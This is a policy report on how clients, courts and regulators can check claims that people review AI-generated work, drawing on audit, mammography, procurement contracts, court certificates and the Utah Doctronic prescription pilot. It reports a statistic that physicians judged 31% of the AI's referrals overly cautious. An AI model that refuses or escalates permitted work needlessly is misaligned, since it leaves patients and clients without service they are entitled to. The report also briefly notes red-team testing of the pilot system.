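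The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) also divides the records on an AI tool. Some documentation belongs in the file for each audit, but the firm can keep much of the material on the tool's development and operation centrally. This avoids repetition, but someone who sees only the audit file can't judge how well the tool was tested. Regulatory accountability for audit quality is unchanged wherever the evidence is kept, as the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) confirms.

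### Mammograms

Breast screening has better information about outcomes than the other fields. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, American clinics must follow up suspicious mammograms and compare them with biopsy results. At least once a year, they must analyse the outcomes for each radiologist and for the clinic as a whole. Since September 2024, they have also had to calculate the cancer detection rate, the share of women called back for more tests, and the share of positive readings that proved to be cancer.

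The federal rules also require a radiologist to read at least 960 mammograms every two years to remain qualified. Like cytology regulators, mammography regulators worry about overwork, but they also worry that radiologists will read too few mammograms to maintain their skill. Consultancy partners who each review a handful of AI drafts a year could also be doing too little to maintain theirs.

The required figures can leave out missed cancers. A clinic must investigate any it learns of, but it may not hear of one if the woman moves away or is diagnosed elsewhere. Researchers can find many of these cancers by linking mammograms to cancer registries. Lehman and colleagues did so in 2017 for nearly 1.7 million examinations by 359 American radiologists, who had detected 87% of the cancers. Most of the radiologists exceeded the recommended detection rate, but almost half called back more women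 than recommended.

Even good records provide little evidence of how well one radiologist performed in one year. A radiologist who reads the minimum of about 480 mammograms a year might see three women with cancer. If she detects only 70% of cancers, she has about a one in three chance of catching all three.

Test sets partly solve this problem by including many more cancers. Britain's PERFORMS scheme gives readers sets of 60 difficult cases with known results and shows them how they compare with their colleagues. In 2023, Yan Chen and colleagues used two of these sets to compare a commercial AI system with 552 readers. At the developer's recommended setting, the AI detected 84% of the cancers, while the average reader detected 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI correctly cleared 89% of the normal cases, compared with 76% for the readers.

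A test score may still be a poor guide to everyday work. Gur and colleagues found in 2008 that nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than in a laboratory test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the opposite when they hid test cases in a hospital's normal work. A test set is therefore most useful for comparing readers under the same conditions and finding the types of cancer they miss, while outcome records are needed to show how patients fare.

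### What consultancies and law firms could copy

The daily limit of 100 slides has no equivalent for reports, which vary far more than slides do. But a consultancy could set individual limits as laboratories do, by measuring each reviewer's accuracy and reducing her workload if she misses too many errors. It would have to decide how to count the work. A statement with a link to the right page might count as half a unit, and a calculation she must redo from the original data as five units. The firm should set these weights by timing careful reviews, because managers who want more output would be tempted to set them too low.

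The five-year look-back would be easier to copy. When a client finds an invented source in a report, the firm could re-check earlier reports that involved the same tool or reviewer. Deloitte's published re-check in Australia did not go that far. A wider search would cost more, but one known failure is a good reason to suspect others, and the firm already knows which tool and reviewer were involved.

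Sampling discarded material could help catch omissions, which ordinary review of a draft handles badly. Suppose the hospitals gave the consultancy 600 documents for the nurse-staffing report and the AI used 60. A reviewer could read a random 100 of the other 540. If three contained something the report should have mentioned, about 16 of the 540 probably do. Lawyers could do the same with contracts that an AI marked as unimportant before a merger. Sampling can't reveal a document that nobody collected, or a precedent missing from the search results.

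Firms could borrow from auditing the habit of deciding in advance how large an error the review must catch. If the hospitals would hire differently at five beds per nurse than at six, the partner should recalculate the ratio rather than only ask whether it "looks reasonable". A quicker check may be enough for a figure that wouldn't affect any decision.

Tests with known answers are harder to build for advice. In the cytology examination, at least three pathologists must agree on the reading of each slide, and a biopsy must confirm the serious abnormalities. A law firm could similarly use old questions on which several experienced lawyers independently reached the same answer. Such a test would leave out the disputed questions on which clients most need advice, so a good score would show that a reviewer catches clear mistakes but not that her judgement is sound.

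Testing reviewers by outcomes transfers least well to professional services. A client can lose a case despite excellent advice, or win because the other side made a mistake. The hospitals might ignore the staffing report, or follow it and run short of nurses because of a flu epidemic. Some parts of the work can be scored later. A quotation is either accurate or not, and a court may eventually decide a disputed point of law. If the report forecasts that nursing vacancies will fall to 5% within a year, someone can compare that with the actual figure, but a wrong forecast doesn't prove the reviewer missed an error she could have found at the time.

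## Disclosure, contract terms and independent assurance

A consultancy that tests its reviewers can still decide who sees the results. It can advertise a good score, or withhold a bad one and say only that a professional reviews all its work. Outsiders could check the claim through a contract, a statement to a court, terms agreed with a regulator, or an independent practitioner who tests it for them. Contracts and court statements are the most developed routes, but so far they have revealed more about whether firms use AI than about how well people check its output.

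### What Australian agencies can demand

Most Australian federal bodies must buy management advice from a panel of approved firms. After the Deloitte affair, the Department of Finance rewrote the panel's templates to cover AI. An agency can now refuse or consent to a firm's use of AI. If it consents, the firm must explain which AI systems it will use, how and to what extent it will use them, and how it will handle data. The work order, which forms the contract, limits the firm to AI systems the agency has approved. The firm must also "conduct quality assurance checks on AI System outputs" and keep detailed records of its AI use. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) advises agencies to consider that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

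The approval clause would have helped most in Deloitte's case. The team used AI tools to complete its citations without the client's agreement, which would now breach the contract however good the report was. The clause on quality checks would have helped less, because Deloitte could have pointed to the review that missed the errors. The department's summary doesn't specify who must check the output or what they must compare it with.

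The government already had similar optional clauses for agencies. Its Digital Transformation Agency published them on 17 March 2025, while Deloitte was working on its report, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), an update from AGS, the government's lawyers. The clauses include detailed duties on human oversight, but only for AI systems built specially for an agency. A consultant who uses AI to write a report has the lighter duties of getting approval, checking quality and keeping records.

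The records the clauses require may not show whether anyone reviewed the report. According to *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, they must cover the AI systems used, how the supplier used them, the data they handled and the other systems they interacted with. A firm could record all of this accurately without noting whether anyone had opened a source. The supplier's duty to hand over the records on request also applies only while it is using AI to deliver the service. Journalists first asked about Deloitte's citations seven weeks after the date of the final report, when such a duty might already have ended.

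As of December 2026, no agency seems to have publicly reported using its right to see a firm's AI records, though some may have used it privately. The right could also make firms more careful if they expect an agency to use it, but there is no evidence yet of this effect.

The Oberon Review, an Australian newspaper, reports that the government plans two more clauses. One would keep consultants fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery". That clause would support the answerability promise, though a liability cap could still limit what the client recovers. The other would require transparency and accountability in how consultants use generative AI, but it would help a client check the act promise only if it covers the human review as well as the tools.

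Private clients can negotiate their own terms. Kiley argues that ordinary audit rights are designed for work with identifiable authors and working papers that a client can inspect, so clients need an express right to information about AI. His suggested clause covers records of AI use and whether the systems kept the client's data. He lists human review before delivery as a separate duty, but the audit clause does not mention records of that review. A client could add a requirement that the firm record who reviewed each report, which sources they opened and what they changed, and provide these records on request for two years after delivery.

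The consultancy probably can't pass the risk on to its software supplier. Maddocks, another Australian law firm, says AI vendors may describe the quality of their products but are generally unwilling to guarantee it in a contract.

### British and American government contracts

Britain's central government relies mostly on questions to bidders. Under Procurement Policy Notice 017, which took effect in February 2025, buyers can ask whether AI will be part of the service, whether AI helped to write the bid and, if so, whether the bidder has checked the text for accuracy. The answers don't affect the bidder's score. A "yes" to the question about checking gives the buyer no more detail than the ordinary claim on a firm's website.

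Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies buy AI. It largely excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing other work, which describes most consultants' use of AI. It suggests that agencies consider requiring contractors to disclose such use. An agency that requires this will learn that a report involved AI, but will still have to ask who checked the report and how.

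### Certificates to a court

Courts began asking lawyers about AI in 2023. That May, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Dozens of other American judges issued orders with differing requirements.

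Other courts decided against this. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate in November 2023 and abandoned it in June 2024 after lawyers objected. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted a policy, effective January 2025, that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in their filings. England's Civil Justice Council proposed in a 2026 consultation that most documents need no declaration if they name a lawyer who takes responsibility for them. American federal courts still had no national rule in December 2026, so lawyers there have to check each court's and judge's requirements.

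Where courts do require a statement, it often covers the use of AI and not the check.

| Court | What the lawyer must state | Does it cover the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court for northern Texas | That AI helped to prepare the brief; leaving this out counts as certifying that it did not | No |
| Federal Court of Canada | That AI generated content in the document | No |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | If AI helped with written submissions, that the author has verified that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant | Yes, and the author can't rely on AI alone to do it |

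Critics say these statements add little. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, argued that such statements duplicate existing duties, such as those under Rule 11, and could discourage lawyers from using helpful tools. A judge also can't tell from a certificate how long the lawyer spent checking, or whether they checked at all. Many lawyers seem to ignore the requirement. Canada's Federal Court received only a handful of AI declarations among tens of thousands of filings in 2024.

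A specific false statement is easier to punish than a vague one. A lawyer who certifies that she "reviewed" a brief can say she did but missed an invented case. If she certifies that she verified the existence of every case, one invented case makes the certificate false, and the court doesn't need to find out how carefully she read. A duty merely to disclose AI use can help in the same way. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer relied on an AI tool that invented cases. Failing to declare the tool's use clearly breached the court's rules, although the lawyer had to pay only C$100 in costs.

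This reply is convincing for the New South Wales version, where the statement is about the check and an opponent has a reason to test it. A consultancy could give its clients a similar statement, for example that a named person opened every cited source. A client could then test it with little effort by opening a few sources. If one citation in ten leads to no source, checking ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad citation, and checking 30 has a 96% chance.

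### Garfield: from full checking to samples

A regulator can insist on full checking at first and relax it as evidence accumulates. In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts letters and court documents but may not propose case law, an area where the regulator considered the risk of hallucination high. The client must approve each step. Named solicitors answer for the firm's work, and the firm must carry the same insurance as other law firms.

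Philip Young, the lawyer who co-founded the firm, said at its launch that he was checking all the output but planned to check only samples as the business grew. The regulator's announcement did not give a sample size or an error rate that would justify the change. Neither the regulator nor the firm seems to have published results since, so clients know who is answerable for errors but not how many get through.

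### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published much more about a similar arrangement, in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't normally let AI do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The physicians' review becomes looser in each phase. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

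| Phase | Who it covers | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often physicians agreed with it. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic also needs written approval before it mentions the agreement in advertising, which reduces the risk that patients mistake a trial for an endorsement.

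Unusually, the agreement allows a doctor to be named as the prescriber on a renewal even though she has had no contact with the patient, and the state will not discipline her merely for relying on the AI in that role. Patients keep their right to sue. The protection from discipline partly avoids a moral crumple zone, because the doctor doesn't risk her licence over a decision she had little part in.

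Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

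The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the clinicians judged each case on information that the AI had gathered, so they may all have missed a symptom it didn't ask about. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse.

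In about 6% of all requests, the AI recommended a renewal that the first physician would not have approved without asking a question first. In phase one, she asks it before the patient gets the drug, in phase two she asks it afterwards, and in phase three she usually never sees the case. Many of these questions may be unnecessary, since the second physician mostly disagreed with the first. But Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, and agreement rates from before such a change might not apply after it.

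About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, which the state thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The permitted drugs include blood thinners, and the pilot is too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious incident would show only that such incidents affect fewer than about 1.2% of patients.

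As with cervical smears, sampling in phase three will measure the system better than it protects individual patients. If the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten are unsafe, a 10% sample would miss all ten in about one month out of three.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. Reviewing every decision makes harm less likely, but officials would need to know how many unsafe renewals the physicians catch to say by how much. The state has since started an independent evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data.

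It can be hard to tell what review a patient will get, even when the terms are published. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the published agreement requires physicians to review every decision. Either the article is wrong or the parties have changed the terms, which the agreement allows them to do in writing.

Utah has extended the approach to other companies, with pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

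In November the state also published draft legislation that defines "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

- looking at only some of the outputs
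- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- establishing only that the software worked or that no field in a form is blank
- treating a clinician's failure to object as approval
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, hurried or poorly informed to judge the case

Phase one of Doctronic's pilot could meet this definition, but phases two and three would not. They could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no such agreement could waive liability for malpractice. The officials describe the draft as "not set in stone", but its distinction is still a good one for firms to adopt now. Sampling may be a reasonable way to oversee a system with a long record of accuracy, but a firm that switches to it should stop telling people that a professional reviews every item.

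### Asking an independent practitioner to test the claim

Few clients have a regulator's power to demand monthly figures. They could instead rely on an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner tests a statement against set criteria and reports a conclusion. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to give a positive opinion that the statement is fairly presented. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the statement is wrong.

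"All AI-assisted work is reviewed by a qualified professional" is too vague to test, because two practitioners could reasonably disagree about what counts as a review. The nurse-staffing consultancy would first have to define its terms. An engagement might then go as follows:

1. The firm states that a senior consultant opened the source of every factual statement in each AI-assisted report before delivery.
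2. The practitioner gets a list of all the reports delivered that year and compares it with the invoices, so that the firm can't leave any out. She also tests how the firm knows which reports involved AI.
3. She draws a random sample of reports and inspects the records that the software created during each review.
4. She opens some of the sources herself and repeats some of the calculations.
5. If the firm also advertises a detection rate, she checks the register of planted errors and whether the reviewers could have known about them.
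6. She reports her conclusion.

Many technology companies already give their customers a SOC 2 report, an assurance report under American accounting standards. It covers a service provider's controls over one or more of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers how the controls were designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is more useful for assessing a claim about human review.

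Many SOC 2 reports deal mainly with security, so a client should check whether human review is among the controls the practitioner tested, and how the firm described it. If the description is "a manager approves each report in the system", the control might pass even if each approval took twenty seconds. Sample size matters too. A practitioner who inspects 25 reports and finds a proper record for each can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the firm's reports lack one.

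Most guidance on checking human oversight also focuses on process. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists seven ways to verify oversight, such as confirming that a person can take control of the system and that its logs would reveal tampering. It classifies all seven as controls, meaning checks on processes, rather than tests. For technical robustness, however, it includes deliberately introducing faults to see whether the system copes. Seeding errors in the material a reviewer checks applies the same method to people.

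### What an ISO certificate covers

A firm may instead point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An outside body audits the system and certifies the parts of the organisation named on the certificate.

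Buscemi and colleagues describe these requirements as process-oriented. The certificate is therefore good evidence for the procedure promise, and better evidence than a policy on the firm's website, because an outsider has examined the system. It doesn't certify that a particular report is accurate or that reviewers find a stated share of errors. Under the Australian model clauses, an agency that commissions its own AI system can require the supplier to comply with the standard, but would still have to ask separately how well people check the output.

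The bodies behind the standard have also been developing ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight of AI systems. Because it contains recommendations rather than requirements, an auditor could not certify a firm against it. It could still help in writing the criteria for an ISAE 3000 engagement, provided the firm adds its own measurable targets.

### Cost, confidentiality and conflicts of interest

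Independent assurance would be much more expensive per report for a small firm than for a large one. Suppose a practitioner spends 150 hours on the engagement at $400 an hour, which comes to $60,000. A consultancy that delivers 500 AI-assisted reports a year would pay $120 per report. One that delivers ten would pay $6,000 per report, or 3% of a $200,000 fee. The firm also has to pay for its own testing and record-keeping.

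A small firm could buy a narrower service called agreed-upon procedures. The practitioner might check 300 randomly chosen citations and report how many exist and support the text, without giving an opinion on the review as a whole. Clients would have to draw their own conclusions, but this may be enough for a firm that mainly wants to show that its sources are real.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for law firms than for consultancies. An assurance practitioner has a duty of confidentiality and can work on the firm's premises, but the lawyers may still need their clients' permission to let her see their files, and sharing privileged advice with an outsider can put the privilege at risk. If only some clients consent, she can sample only their files, and the lawyers may have taken more care with those. Her report should therefore state how much of the firm's work she couldn't examine.

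Clients may not see the full SOC 2 report. It is usually available only to customers and others who understand the service, often under a confidentiality agreement. A firm can therefore advertise that it has a report without publicly disclosing the exceptions in it.

The large audit firms are obvious candidates for this work because they know how to test controls and already sell assurance on AI. But they also sell advice on setting up AI controls, and a firm that assured a review process it had designed would be checking its own work. Professional ethics rules restrict this. The rules are less helpful with a second problem: audit firms use AI themselves and make similar claims about human review. If one firm set a demanding standard for a rival's consultants, clients could ask why its own consultants don't meet it.

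The firm being tested also normally chooses and pays the practitioner. Audits of public companies have the same conflict of interest, but regulators inspect those auditors' files. No regulator seems to inspect reports on human review of AI in the same way. A large buyer such as a government could reduce the conflict by choosing the practitioner itself. It could also ask what share of seeded errors the practitioner's own reviewers find, though many audit firms might struggle to answer.

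As of December 2026, no large consultancy, law firm or audit firm seems to have published an independent assurance report on how well its people review AI output.

### A claim that a client could check

The nurse-staffing consultancy could replace "all AI-assisted work is reviewed by a qualified professional" with the seven lines below. The numbers are invented, but the ranges follow from the earlier formulas. The limit of 120 sources a day allows three minutes per source over six hours of checking.

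| Item | What the firm would write | Could a firm state it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | This statement covers every report we delivered between January and June in which AI drafted text, found sources or did calculations. | Yes, if it tracks where its staff use AI |
| Reviewer | A senior consultant with at least five years' experience in the subject, who did not produce the draft, reviewed each report. | Yes |
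| Minimum checks | The reviewer opened the source of every factual statement and recalculated every figure behind a recommendation. | Yes, if it enforces the rule and keeps logs |
| Workload limit | No reviewer checked more than 120 sources in a day. | Yes, once it sets a limit and counts the work |
| Measured detection rate | Our reviewers found 160 of 200 planted errors, or 80% (likely range 74% to 85%). Results for each type of error are on our website. | Only after months of seeding |
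| Sample size | A blind re-review of 300 random statements from delivered reports found one error, which suggests an error rate below about 1.6%. | Only after a re-review |
| Who verified it | A named practitioner, who has never advised us on AI, gave reasonable assurance on this statement under ISAE 3000. | Seldom, because it needs an outside engagement |

The first four lines make the procedure and act promises specific enough to disprove. The next two give evidence for the effect promise, and the firm would have to repeat the measurements after changing its AI model or raising its reviewers' workload. Answerability belongs in the contract, next to the liability cap. A firm that has not done the work behind the last three lines can write "not yet measured" or "not yet verified" in them, which would tell clients more than omitting the lines.
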